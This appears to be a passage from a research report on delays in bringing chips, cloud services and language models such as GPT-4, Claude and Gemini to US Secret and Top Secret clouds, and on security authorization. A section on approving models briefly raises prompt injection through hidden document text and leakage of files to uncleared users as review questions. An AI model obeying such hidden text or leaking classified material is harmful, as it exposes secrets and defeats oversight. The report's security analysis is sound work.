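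By October, Amazon was looking for customers for its "AI and HPC Supercomputing Pods" (HPC is high-performance computing). In a newsletter, AWS (2026) invited federal agencies, national laboratories, universities and companies to a November session on the pods, where they could learn how to reserve capacity. The invitation doesn't make clear whether Amazon has already built some of these pods or is taking reservations for ones it has yet to build.

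If construction began at the end of 2026 and the first building took 18 months, its chips would start running in mid-2028, more than two and a half years after the announcement. Amazon could install some hardware sooner in existing buildings, but gigawatt-scale capacity depends on new buildings and power supplies.

Amazon announced a more specific commitment on August 26, 2026, according to *AWS, NVIDIA to Deploy 2M GPUs, Build Federal AI Factories* (Edwards, 2026). Amazon and Nvidia plan to provide 100,000 GPUs for government work at Impact Level 6 and above, which means Secret or higher. Unlike the 1.3 gigawatts, this figure excludes GovCloud. Amazon gave no delivery date for these GPUs, but said its wider expansion will add 2 million Nvidia GPUs to its data centers worldwide in 2027 and 2028.

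The government's 100,000 chips would equal 5% of that wider expansion. At 2 kilowatts each, they would need about 200 megawatts, or 15% of the planned 1.3 gigawatts. Amazon did not say whether they count toward that total or which generation they will be. Blackwells arriving in 2028 would be about three years behind the B200's commercial release, but the lag could be close to zero if Nvidia has only just released the chips.

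Amazon has two Secret and two Top Secret regions, so an even split of 100,000 current GPUs would put 25,000 in each. All 100,000 in one place would be a serious training site, but nobody could combine Secret and Top Secret chips in a single run the way they could combine chips within one commercial region. Most of the GPUs may also be in use for other work. Intelligence agencies, the Defense Department and defense contractors already use Amazon's classified clouds, and Amazon is offering the intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in credits to move more of their work there.

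The Energy Department is another likely customer. On the day of Levy's speech, its nuclear weapons agency announced a cloud for secret nuclear data, set up with Amazon. The agency plans to use it for its first projects under the Genesis Mission, a government program to apply AI to science. Such work would compete with any large training run for the same chips.

### CoreWeave and Leidos

Amazon plans to extend a cloud it already operates. CoreWeave, which rents GPUs to the largest AI companies, is trying to bring commercial AI computing into classified buildings while working outside the established government clouds. *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) reports that CoreWeave announced a partnership with the defense contractor Leidos on July 30, 2026, to serve US intelligence and defense agencies.

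CoreWeave will install its platform in data centers accredited as SCIFs (Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities), the sealed spaces where agencies store and study classified intelligence. Leidos will handle accreditation, security design, cyber operations and the connection to agencies' work. The arrangement is closer to Google's air-gapped product, which is installed in a customer's building, than to Amazon's shared regions.

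Constantin argues that clearance, not chip supply, is the constraint on this business. CoreWeave does have good access to chips, and was one of the smaller companies Nvidia favored during the H100 shortage. If Constantin is right, the hardware lag at such a site would depend mainly on how quickly Leidos could get the building and equipment approved, because CoreWeave could use the same GPU supply as its commercial business.

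Amazon's record supports this only in part. It had clearance to run the Secret Region long before the H100 existed, and the chip still took a year to get there. Approval of the new servers may have caused some of that delay, but so may the shortage of H100s or a lack of suitable space and power. A company that starts with plenty of GPUs and no accredited buildings could easily take longer than Amazon to install its first chip, and then less time to install each new generation.

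## How long language models take to reach Secret and Top Secret clouds

In November 2025, Amazon's Secret cloud customers got a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic language model, 54 days after its commercial release. No server or GPU in Amazon's announcements had reached them nearly as fast. But they had waited more than two years for Bedrock, the service that runs the model. Microsoft's Top Secret cloud customers waited about as long for official approval to use OpenAI's GPT-4.

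### GPT-4 in Microsoft's Top Secret cloud

OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023. A copy began running in Azure Government Top Secret 415 days later, on May 2, 2024. *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies* (Manson, 2024) reported that Microsoft had worked on the system for 18 months and overhauled an existing AI supercomputer in Iowa for it. Microsoft said this was the first time a major language model had run fully cut off from the internet.

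The lag was shorter than the 18 months of work because Microsoft started in 2022, before GPT-4 was public. William Chappell, the Microsoft executive who announced the system, said his team wasn't sure at first how to do it. Microsoft's major investment in OpenAI probably helped it prepare before the release. A company that started the same work on the day of GPT-4's release would have finished in September 2024.

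The lag also depends on which date counts as GPT-4's general availability. OpenAI offered the model to paying ChatGPT subscribers in March 2023 but did not open it to all paying software developers until July 6. Counted from July, the lag to deployment was 301 days, or about 10 months.

Agencies could not yet use the model in May 2024 because defense officials still had to approve it, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Microsoft deploys air-gapped AI for classified defense, intelligence customers* (2024). DefenseScoop's *Microsoft deploys GPT-4 large language model for Pentagon use* (2024) reported that Chappell would not predict when approval would come, because "the government has a say".

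*Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels* (Phillips, 2025) gives approval dates for the service through which Microsoft offers OpenAI's models. It gives no exact date for the Top Secret approval, which came between the start of 2025 and the announcement on April 16.

| Milestone | Date | Time since GPT-4's release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 running in the Top Secret cloud | May 2, 2024 | 13.5 months |
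| Service authorized at Impact Levels 4 and 5 (unclassified) | September 2024 | About 18 months |
| Service authorized for Top Secret | January to mid-April 2025 | 21.5 to 25 months |
| Service authorized at IL6 (Secret) | Early February 2025 | About 23 months |

The model therefore ran in the Top Secret cloud for 8 to 11.5 months before its service was authorized. Unclassified defense users also waited about 18 months for approval, so secrecy explains only part of the two-year wait. The table uses the date of the IL6 approval, which Microsoft announced about ten weeks later.

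OpenAI had replaced GPT-4 by the time agencies had permission to use it. Its successor, GPT-4o, came out on May 13, 2024, 11 days after GPT-4 went live in the Top Secret cloud. The Top Secret copy was static, so it did not learn from users' files and questions. That protects secrets, but the model improves only when somebody installs a new version. Microsoft may have installed one before the approval, which covered the service and not one particular model. If so, agencies' first approved model was newer than GPT-4, and the lag was shorter than the table shows.

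### Bedrock and the models that came with it

Amazon opened Bedrock in its Top Secret cloud in January 2025. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock launches with Claude 3.5 Sonnet* announced the service as already authorized, so its date is comparable with the approval of Microsoft's service in early 2025, not with that service's deployment in May 2024. By that measure, the two services became usable for Top Secret work within about three and a half months of each other, although Microsoft announced its service eight months before Amazon did.

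The Top Secret version of Bedrock opened with an upgraded release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Titan Text Embeddings v2, an Amazon model that turns text into lists of numbers so that search software can find related passages. Secret-East got Bedrock ten months later, with the same Titan model, Claude Gov Sonnet 4.5 and Nova Lite, a small general-purpose model from Amazon. The table measures the lag for Claude Gov Sonnet 4.5 from the release of the ordinary Claude Sonnet 4.5.

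| Product | Commercial release | Classified cloud | Arrival | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock | September 28, 2023 | Top Secret | January 2025 | 15 to 16 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | October 22, 2024 | Top Secret | January 2025 | 71 to 101 days |
| Titan Text Embeddings v2 | April 30, 2024 | Top Secret | January 2025 | 8 to 9 months |
| Bedrock | September 28, 2023 | Secret-East | November 22, 2025 | 26 months |
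| Claude Gov Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 | Secret-East | November 22, 2025 | 54 days |
| Nova Lite | December 3, 2024 | Secret-East | November 22, 2025 | 11.5 months |
| Titan Text Embeddings v2 | April 30, 2024 | Secret-East | November 22, 2025 | 19 months |

The two Claude models were two to three months behind, while Bedrock took well over a year to reach one cloud and more than two years to reach the other. Amazon was already running the Titan model in the Top Secret cloud in January 2025, so by then it had moved the model across an air gap and got it approved for data more sensitive than Secret. Secret customers still waited another ten months for it, almost certainly because they had no Bedrock to run it on.

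A shortage of suitable chips doesn't easily explain that wait. Amazon had announced H100 servers in its Secret cloud 15 months before Bedrock opened there, though it may have installed too few for a shared service. A higher classification level doesn't seem to mean a longer lag either, since both Amazon and Microsoft served Top Secret customers first. Intelligence agencies had been asking for these tools, and Amazon's original classified contract was with them.

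The model's GovCloud release also suggests that the air gap caused little delay. AWS's *Anthropic’s Claude Sonnet 4.5 is now in Amazon Bedrock* (2025) announced the ordinary version in GovCloud on November 10, 42 days after its commercial release. The government variant reached the Secret region 12 days later, whereas the M6id server took more than two years to get from GovCloud to the Secret region.

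### Why the first model takes longest

Before anyone can use a language model in a classified cloud, the provider has to install servers with accelerators, along with software that loads the model and divides users' requests among the chips. It also has to set up access controls, usage records, filters for unwanted content and an address at which other programs can call the model. All of this has to work without the internet and pass a security review.

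A second model can use most of what was set up for the first, because it arrives mainly as a file of model weights, with some settings and code. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* quotes a source close to Palantir, the defense software company that hosted Claude on military networks, as saying that replacing one model with another there is "simple".

This gives a rough formula for the lag of a model:

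model lag = the longer of (platform opening date − model release date) and (time to adapt, approve and load the model)

For Titan in Secret-East, the first term was 571 days, and the model was presumably ready long before then. For Claude Gov Sonnet 4.5, the first term was 54 days. The model was there on opening day, so unless Anthropic began work on the government variant before the commercial release, adapting, approving and loading it took at most 54 days and may well have taken less.

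The short Claude lags partly reflect the timing of the launches, because Amazon could choose a recent model for each one, and any recent model would have had a short lag. The lags show that a new model can reach a classified cloud quickly, at least when a provider wants one for a launch, but not how often Amazon has replaced the models since. The best test would be a series of dated updates to a classified platform that was already running, and Amazon does not appear to have published one.

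The formula also assumes that the new model can run on the existing platform. A much larger model may need more memory than the installed servers have, and some models need newer chips or different software. The provider then has to extend the platform, and hardware again delays the model.

### Gemini and Claude by other routes

Google's experience fits this explanation, with one complication. Google Cloud's air-gapped product had Secret and Top Secret authorization by April 2024, but Google did not offer its Gemini models there until 16 months later, on August 27, 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025).

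The missing part was evidently a way to run the models. Techzine's *Google brings Gemini to on-premises data centers with Distributed Cloud* reported that Google relied on Nvidia to supply Blackwell systems for Gemini at customers' own sites. The platform in the formula therefore includes the particular chips and software that a company's models need, as well as an authorized building with servers.

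Google first released Gemini in December 2023, and isolated customers could get some version of it almost 21 months later. They probably waited much less time for the latest version. Gemini 2.5 had been generally available since June 17, 2025, and a customer who received it on the first day of isolated availability would have been 71 days behind, about the same as Amazon's Top Secret customers with Claude.

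These Google dates mark when a product went on sale. Before an agency can use it, the agency has to install the equipment in its own building and get the AI service approved. The IL6 authorization that Palmer announced came three months before Gemini became generally available on the isolated product. Google Cloud's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped* lists approved components individually, with GPU servers and a search service as separate entries, so approval of the cloud does not automatically cover every model in it.

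Claude also reached classified networks before Bedrock did. According to Scientific American, Anthropic became the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's requirements for classified use in late 2024, and Palantir hosted the model. Some Secret users probably had a version of Claude about a year before Amazon opened Bedrock in Secret-East. Bedrock's 26 months are the wait for Amazon's general service, and the wait for a first Claude model was shorter.

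Anthropic first released Claude in March 2023, so its models took about 20 months to get that clearance. GPT-4 took 21.5 to 25 months to reach authorized use at Top Secret, and Gemini took almost 21 months to become available for isolated sites. These milestones differ, but for all three companies the first model took close to two years.

### The Pentagon's 30-day target

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a much shorter target. In an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department, he told the department's AI office to arrange with vendors for the latest models to be "deployed within 30 days of public release". He also made this a primary criterion for future model purchases.

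None of the lags measured above meets the 30-day target. Claude Gov Sonnet 4.5 would have missed it by 24 days in the Secret region, and the ordinary version would have missed it by 12 days in GovCloud, though both arrived before Hegseth's order. These lags are close enough to the target that 30 days looks feasible for a new version of a model on an existing platform, but it looks very optimistic for a new vendor or a new network.

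Hegseth did not define deployment, which matters given Microsoft's experience with GPT-4. If a model counts as deployed once it is running, a vendor could meet the target months before anyone has permission to use it. He also did not say that the 30-day target applies to classified networks, although he wanted GenAI.mil, the department's portal for AI models, to offer leading models at every classification level.

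To save time, the strategy includes a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by statute. Hegseth also wanted parts of the department to accept each other's security approvals more quickly, and he was willing to take more risk, writing that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". If these measures shorten the lag, the reduction would come partly from less checking rather than faster work.

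The White House followed on June 5 with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which calls for making the most advanced models available to national security staff "without delay" but sets no deadline for delivering a model. Defense and intelligence agencies had 120 days, until October 3, to revise their purchasing processes so that they could take on new models rapidly, though an agency could meet that deadline without installing any.

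Two other parts of the directive could affect model lag, one by shortening it and the other by lengthening it. Agencies had the same 120 days to begin setting up exchanges for sharing models across separate secure networks. If those work, one agency may be able to reuse a model that another has already brought in. But the directive also requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially change an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Commercial providers update their models often, sometimes with little notice, and each substantial update to a model on government systems would need approval.

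### What has reached classified networks since

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to put their AI on its classified networks. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* lists them as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Reflection. Oracle joined later that day. The agreements cover IL6 and a level for more restricted data that the department calls Impact Level 7, which is not one of the four levels in DISA's guide.

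May 1 is the date of the agreements, not of delivery, and the Pentagon did not say when the models would be available. A month later, the White House's *Fact Sheet* on the June directive nevertheless described the agreements as a step that "places advanced AI systems directly in the hands of our warfighters".

The first substantial evidence of use came in September. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported comments by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, about the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for analyzing military intelligence. Maven users had OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Michael said they much preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Anthropic's models and found Grok faster than either.

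Michael had led the department's side of a dispute with Anthropic, so his account of what users prefer is hardly neutral. His remarks do show that at least two other companies' models were in use on classified systems within about four months of the May agreements. But he gave no version numbers or installation dates, so outsiders can't use his remarks to calculate the lag or tell whether the department met its 30-day target for any classified model. It is also unclear how many of the eight companies had delivered something by then.

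Authorization had not led to wide use before that. Microsoft's OpenAI service had approval for both Secret and Top Secret by April 2025, but a year later Scientific American wrote that Claude had until recently been the only large language model publicly known to operate on the Pentagon's classified systems. Michael also said the department had relied on a single model. The intelligence agencies may have used Microsoft's service more without disclosing it. The Pentagon may have taken longer to move from authorization to regular use than Amazon took to load a new version of Claude.

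### ChatGPT's wait on an unclassified portal

GenAI.mil is a good test of how fast the Pentagon can add a new vendor because the key dates are public. The department opened the portal in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and said that other companies' models would soon follow. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced on February 9 that ChatGPT was coming. By June 16, the company expected it to arrive in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*).

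ChatGPT went live on the Pentagon's generative AI portal on August 31, which was 203 days after OpenAI's announcement and almost nine months after Gemini. Grok arrived at about the same time. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, notes that both had clearance at Impact Level 5, for sensitive but unclassified data, so an air gap around secret data can't explain the delay. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, mentions "months of security testing".

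The 203 days run from an announcement, not from the commercial release of a particular model, so they are not a lag in the sense used for the other products. They also don't strictly test the 30-day target, which is meant for the delivery of new models under future purchases. But they show how long adding a vendor can take, even under a strategy that prioritizes speed. In June, OpenAI said only a few weeks of work remained, and its estimate turned out to be about eight weeks too optimistic.

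Adding a later model can also involve more than copying files. GenAI.mil was already running when OpenAI made its announcement, yet ChatGPT took nearly seven months to appear on it, probably because GenAI.mil is a portal rather than a hosting service like Bedrock. Bedrock runs models from several companies on one platform that Amazon controls. OpenAI brought its own product to GenAI.mil, with its own features for files and projects, so adding it was probably closer to installing a second platform than to loading a second model.

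### Replacing Anthropic's models

The Pentagon's removal of Anthropic's models is the other test, this time on classified systems. In late February 2026, after the two sides failed to agree on limits to military use, Hegseth allowed six months to move the work to another provider, according to Bloomberg's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). The deadline therefore fell at the end of August.

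In mid-March the department's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, estimated it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products used for operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). By September 10, Michael said the transition was about 90% complete. He said the Maven work had moved "months ago", which suggests that the replacement models were running there by early July at the latest, a little over four months after the order.

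The rest of the replacement took until about the start of October. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean news article, cites a BBC report that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude by October 5. The article attributes the missed deadline to the number of systems containing the model. The whole replacement took about 220 days, or just over seven months, and finished about five weeks late.

Loading new weights can account for only a small part of that time. The source close to Palantir who called the swap simple was describing only the model. Each team had built software, instructions and working habits around Claude, and had to adapt them to a model with different strengths and typical mistakes. Any replacement also had to pass security reviews. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office there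 "takes months and months and months".

Seven months is probably too long an estimate for an ordinary upgrade. A team moving from one Claude model to the next would keep the same vendor, contract and hosting arrangement, and most of its instructions would still work. However, most upgrades would lack the urgency and senior backing that the department gave this change. Seven months is a fair estimate of how long a large organization needs to change vendors on classified systems when the old model is already part of its daily work.

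The shortest lag in the record was for Claude Gov Sonnet 4.5, which reached Amazon's Secret region in under two months. About three months later, the Pentagon ordered its staff to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense users who depended on the model then had to wait until another company's model was ready. A vendor's short lag is much less useful to a customer who may have to replace that vendor.

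### A current model without agents

Even an agency with the newest model may be far behind commercial customers, because much of what those customers now do with models depends on the surrounding software. They connect models to their own programs through an API (a standard way for one program to call another) and build agents, which use other software to carry out multi-step tasks.

One official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude subscription. The official complained that GenAI.mil had no API access, could not be used to build agents, and could not work inside an email inbox. The time comparison is one person's estimate, and these comments concern the unclassified portal. The GenAI.mil task force had been training sailors to build agents in July, so the official may have lacked access or wanted more capable agents.

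The clearest evidence from the classified side is Amazon's launch announcement for Bedrock in its Top Secret cloud. Bedrock opened there in January 2025 without Agents, a tool for building AI agents, or Knowledge Bases, which lets a model search a customer's documents. Amazon planned to add both later. Commercial customers had had both features since November 28, 2023, so the Top Secret version was already more than 13 months behind on them at launch, even though its main model was only about three months behind.

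The Secret-East launch in November 2025 was more complete on paper, since AWS promoted the service there for building and running agents. The military did not necessarily use those tools. Kahn described Claude on the Pentagon's classified systems in early 2026 as closer to a chatbot, placed on top of existing software and available only in parts of it.

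## Security authorization and its share of the delay

GPT-4 ran in Microsoft's Top Secret cloud for at least eight months before the government authorized the service that offers it. The government also approves the building that houses the computers, the cloud region inside it, and each application an agency builds there. A provider can reuse its building and region approvals for years, so those approvals delay a new region much more than a new product in an existing region.

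| Approval | Who submits the evidence | Who decides | What carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building, Top Secret intelligence | The project's security manager | An intelligence agency's accrediting official | The whole accreditation, if the building needed no waiver |
| Building, IL6 | The provider, once it has a contract | Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) | An existing clearance for the same site |
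| Region, Top Secret | An assessor appointed by the deciding official | The intelligence community's chief information officer, or another designated official | Other agencies' assessments |
| Region, IL6 | The provider and an independent assessor, with a defense agency as sponsor | DISA's authorizing official | Assessments of the provider's unclassified cloud |
| Added service | The provider, then an assessor | Usually the official responsible for the region | Evidence on the building, staff and network |
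| Agency's application | The agency's program office | The agency's authorizing official | Everything the provider's approval covers |

### The building

Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 705, *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2010), requires agencies to handle sensitive compartmented information only in a facility (SCIF) that has already been accredited. Such information is intelligence that needs extra protection, usually because it could reveal a source or method. The head of an intelligence agency decides whether to accredit a facility or delegates that decision to a single named official.

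According to a presentation by the Society of American Military Engineers (SAME, 2024), the building's design is reviewed by a specialist in TEMPEST, the field concerned with signals that leak from electronic equipment. The project must also submit a standard checklist. Adamo Security, a vendor in this business, writes that officials often prefer asking questions to reading plans that can be hundreds of pages long. The answers arrive slowly by email, which delays accreditation.

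If one intelligence agency accredits a SCIF without a waiver, *ICS 705-1*, a standard issued under the directive, requires all the others to accept it. A second agency should therefore not need to repeat the accreditation before using a Top Secret cloud in the same building.

Authorization works differently for Secret regions. DISA requires a provider that keeps Secret data in its own buildings to have a facility clearance from DCSA, which can grant one only after a government contract has produced a form setting out the security requirements. A company with no cleared building therefore can't get IL6 authorization before it wins a contract. Amazon and Microsoft have already met this requirement. CoreWeave may not have, which could be one reason it chose a defense contractor as its partner.

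### The region

For IL6, a defense agency first has to sponsor the provider. DISA's *DoD Cloud Authorization Process* (2024) describes the remaining steps. The provider submits a readiness report, a security plan, a test plan and a description of its architecture. An independent assessor then tests the system, and a joint team from DISA and the sponsor checks the results. The provider fixes any problems, and the assessor tests again. A defense security group comments on the team's recommendation before DISA's authorizing official decides.

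A successful provider receives a provisional authorization, which has an expiration date and may carry conditions. The sponsor has to lend the team at least two reviewers, and DISA warns that the review will take longer if those reviewers have little experience with the process.

At IL6, DCSA joins DISA in validating the assessment. Otherwise the process largely matches the one for sensitive unclassified data. DISA expects the Secret infrastructure to be an exact or close copy of the provider's commercial product, so much of the earlier evidence should still apply. This description comes from the January 2025 edition of DISA's guide. Knox Systems' *DoD Cloud Computing SRG* dates the current edition to December 2025, so some details may have changed.

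Top Secret regions come under ODNI's ICD 503, *Intelligence Community Information Environment Risk Management*, which the intelligence community revised in October 2024. The directive makes the community's chief information officer, or someone that officer designates, responsible for authorizing shared services. The authorizing official must be a government employee and can't also assess the system. The official must approve a system separately on each network, so a service approved for Secret data needs another approval before it can run at Top Secret.

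### An added service

A service that joins an authorized region uses the region's guards, cleared staff, network defenses and login system, so the assessor can concentrate on what is new. An application designed for a government-approved platform can inherit more than 80% of its required security controls, according to *Outpaced*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (Carroll, 2026). That figure is for applications, but a provider adding a service to its own region probably saves a comparable amount of work.

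The provider must give the Defense Department 30 days' notice of a significant change, and DISA can revoke the region's authorization if the provider makes an unapproved change that affects the region's risk. After the change, an assessor tests the system and writes a new report. It is not always clear which changes are significant. A new database service probably qualifies, while a new type of server within EC2 may not.

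Some services need a further review. The National Security Agency may have to evaluate a service for managing encryption keys before agencies will trust it, and the evaluation takes at least three months. An outside company that sells finished software on Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud also needs a separate provisional authorization for that software, although it can reuse much of the cloud provider's evidence. One advantage of offering a model through Bedrock is that the model becomes part of a service Amazon has already had approved.

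### Why a language model is harder to approve

Most existing controls cover things such as who can log in, how a system encrypts data and what it records. A hosted language model can meet all of them and still leave an official with difficult questions. Could text hidden in a document make the model ignore its instructions? If the model can search an agency's files, will it reveal their contents to users who aren't cleared to read them? How would anyone check what the model learned in training?

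Answering these questions requires tests that a conventional review doesn't include, and people who know how to run them. Carroll reports that assessors routinely ask for irrelevant hardware documents when they review cloud systems. Assessors are even less familiar with AI models. In her hypothetical example, a program wants to field AI-controlled drones, and its engineers spend weeks explaining why some of the usual evidence is meaningless for a model or impossible to produce.

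These questions are hardest to answer for the first model. Once an official has accepted a set of tests and limits for it, a provider can offer the same kind of evidence for the next, unless the new model can do something the official hasn't considered, such as operate other software.

### The agency's application

An agency building on an authorized service still needs its own authorization to operate (ATO). Its program office prepares the evidence, and its authorizing official decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The agency can rely on the provider's approval for everything the provider controls, but it has to account for its own software, users and data.

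The same software may need another authorization to operate (ATO) when different people use it for a different mission. According to Carroll, program managers and contractors often assume that the provider's authorization covers their use too. A military system that handles compartmented intelligence needs approval from both the Defense Department and the intelligence community.

This wait usually comes on top of the measured lags, which end when a provider makes a product available in the classified region. An agency with no approved application could then need many more months before using the product for real work.

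### How long approval takes

Carroll searched public and internal government records for typical approval times and found none, either for the whole process or for any stage. Typical times are hard to establish partly because people start counting at different points. Program managers count from the contract, authorizing officials from when they receive a complete file, and contractors from when they learn what the official wants.

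The best figures found on approval delays come from a cybersecurity firm's internal survey of 20 projects at several federal agencies, where approval took up to 36 months. More than half the projects lost time waiting for passwords or access to government websites. The survey gives no average, and most of the projects were probably not cloud services in classified regions.

AWS says complex security rules often delay commercial technology from reaching classified users by 18 to 24 months. That estimate is for outside companies trying to put their products on Amazon's classified clouds, and AWS published it to promote a program that helps them. It is close to the median lag for Amazon's own standard servers, but the two delays may have different causes.

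Microsoft's OpenAI service provides better evidence because several of its dates are public. The wait for Top Secret authorization took up 8 to 11.5 months of a total lag of 21.5 to 25 months, or 37% to 46%. This is a rough estimate of the time that approval added, because Microsoft may have kept testing the system during those months and some of the security work probably took place before them.

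By Phillips's dates, DISA approved the same service for Secret data four to five months after approving it for sensitive unclassified data. If DISA reviewed the Secret version only after finishing the unclassified one, the additional review took at most five months, or about a fifth of the 23 months since GPT-4's release.

Authorization probably explains much less of the delay for standard servers. EC2 already had approval for Secret data when M7i came out. If the new server type needed only the 30-day notice, the notice period would account for about 4% of the 24-month median lag. A six-month review would account for a quarter. Most of M7i's 23-month delay probably came from something other than security review, unless its file sat in a queue.

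### Waiting for a sponsor

A service can go unapproved for years without being reviewed, because DISA doesn't assess a service unless a defense agency sponsors it. Some of the services missing from Amazon's Secret list may lack a sponsor, but an outsider couldn't tell them from services that had failed a review.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found that agencies wanted new unclassified cloud services but were unwilling to sponsor them, partly because they would have to hire more staff. Carroll, who reports this finding, also describes a Pentagon technology program that encountered authorizing officials with backlogs of more than a year. One official with only a handful of staff may be responsible for hundreds of systems.

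Carroll's drone example is invented, but she based it on interviews and published accounts. The assessor has one or two weeks to examine the system, and the assessment is complete about a month later. The file then waits several months for the authorizing official, who returns it because a document is missing, and it rejoins the queue. Carroll concludes that companies seeking their first approval lose the most time early on, while they look for an official and try to learn the requirements.

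Amazon and Microsoft avoid much of this because they already have sponsors, cleared buildings and experienced staff, but they still depend on an agency wanting the particular service. Carroll also says approval can be faster in the intelligence community than in the Defense Department, because the intelligence community has fewer layers of management and a single process. That may be another reason Bedrock reached Top Secret customers first.

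### Accepting another agency's approval

Under reciprocity, one agency accepts another's security assessment instead of repeating it. ODNI tells intelligence agencies to do this as far as practical, but lets each agency's authorizing official demand more testing. If two agencies disagree, the intelligence community's chief information officer mediates and can make a recommendation to the head of the agency that objects. The rule for secure facilities is stricter, since an agency can't reject another's SCIF just because its own official wants another review.

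The rule is also stricter about allies' decisions. If Britain, Canada, Australia or New Zealand authorizes one of its own national systems for American intelligence at an equivalent classification level, US intelligence agencies must accept that decision.

Reciprocity often fails in the Defense Department. The Department of the Air Force alone has had more than two dozen authorizing officials, who don't all want the same controls or paperwork. An official may not know that another has already approved a system, and needs permission to see the approval file. Officials also gain little by accepting someone else's judgment, and could be blamed for a breach if they do. Carroll says program offices frequently give up and prepare a new file.

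Congress has tried to change this. In its defense act for fiscal 2025, it told the military to develop a policy under which its branches would accept one another's security evidence. The act for fiscal 2026 requires deadlines for authorization, written reasons for delays and reports to Congress twice a year. Those reports may include the approval times that Carroll couldn't find. The 2026 requirements don't apply to the intelligence community's authorizing officials, so they may do little to reduce delays in Top Secret regions.

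### Continuous authorization

An ordinary ATO approves a system as it stands on a particular date, while continuous authorization approves the process a team uses to write, test and monitor its software. The team can then release updates without asking for a new decision each time. Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit, received a continuous authorization in 2018, and the Defense Department published criteria for others in 2024.

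Continuous authorization has made updates much faster for teams that have it, but it doesn't make a first approval easier. Carroll found that nearly every claim of approval in a day or in 90 days came from a program that had already done most of the work. In a classified cloud, continuous authorization could therefore help more with new versions of an existing service than with the first language model, though the provider would still have to move each version across the air gap.

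The Pentagon has also announced broader changes. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Authorization to Operate* reported a plan to use AI tools to shorten software reviews that take months or years. In September 2025, the department introduced a new framework that relies more on automation and reciprocity. In August 2026, Carroll considered the framework too recent to judge.

AWS reports that its partners have cut the time a commercial AI company spends preparing for classified approval from more than a year to a few months. Some partners do this by offering a platform that is already approved, so the company has less to prove. The claim covers only preparation, not the government's decision, and AWS does not support it with a count of companies or a list of dates.

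### The January 2026 memo

Hegseth's AI strategy for the Department of War, which set the 30-day target for new models, lists ATOs among the "blockers" to remove. Hegseth also tells officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war" and calls for rapid reciprocity. The strategy's Barrier Removal Board can probably waive DISA's rules on sponsorship and 30 days' notice, because they are department policy, not statute. But ICD 503 belongs to the Director of National Intelligence, so the board probably can't waive it for Top Secret intelligence systems.

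The department does not appear to have published what the board has waived or how much time that saved. The best available test is discouraging, since ChatGPT had a 203-day wait to join the unclassified GenAI.mil portal.

### Is slow review worth it?

The best argument for careful review is that a leak of classified data often cannot be undone. Classified systems also connect to one another, and ODNI warns that a risk accepted by one intelligence agency is in effect accepted by all of them. An official who approves a faulty service in a shared region could expose every agency that uses it.

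Inspections find faults even at sites that are already cleared. GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026) reports that DCSA carried out more than 4,600 security reviews in fiscal 2025 and documented over 800 violations and more than 1,000 open vulnerabilities associated with contractors' cleared facilities. These figures cover contractors of all kinds, so they don't show how often a review stops a dangerous cloud service.

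Delay can also weaken security. An AWS employee told Carroll that lengthy authorization can keep the company from bringing more secure designs to its GovCloud, Secret and Top Secret customers. A former intelligence officer described critical software fixes "sitting on the shelf" until they had an ATO, and believed that faulty software had led to civilian deaths. Both are individual accounts, and Amazon would benefit from faster approval.

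The rules don't require every patch to wait for a full review. To keep a provisional authorization, a provider has to fix or reduce known vulnerabilities within 30, 90 or 180 days. Redesigned services and major updates are more likely to be delayed than patches, and agencies may have to keep using an older design that is fully patched but less secure.

The need for careful review justifies the time that assessors spend testing a system and the provider spends fixing it, but not the months when a file waits for a sponsor or sits in an official's queue and nobody is looking for faults. Adding reviewers and publishing requirements could shorten that wait without making the tests easier to pass. Waiving the tests would also save time, but agencies would then have to find the faults while using the system.

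## Moving software and hardware into an isolated region

A provider still has to get an approved product into the isolated region and make it work there. Amazon and Microsoft publish little about how they do this. The most informative public sources are manuals for smaller isolated products, talks about building ordinary regions, and Amazon's job advertisements for engineers with security clearances.

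### How a software update gets in

An update normally begins in the commercial cloud. In Azure, according to Microsoft, developers test a change on their own systems and then in an environment they share with related teams. The change then goes to the canary regions, which are full Azure regions with a small, mostly invited set of users. Next, a pilot phase tests it on more kinds of hardware before Microsoft rolls it out region by region. Microsoft requires a waiting time between stages so that faults can appear, and it sets the pace through central policies rather than leaving it to the developers.

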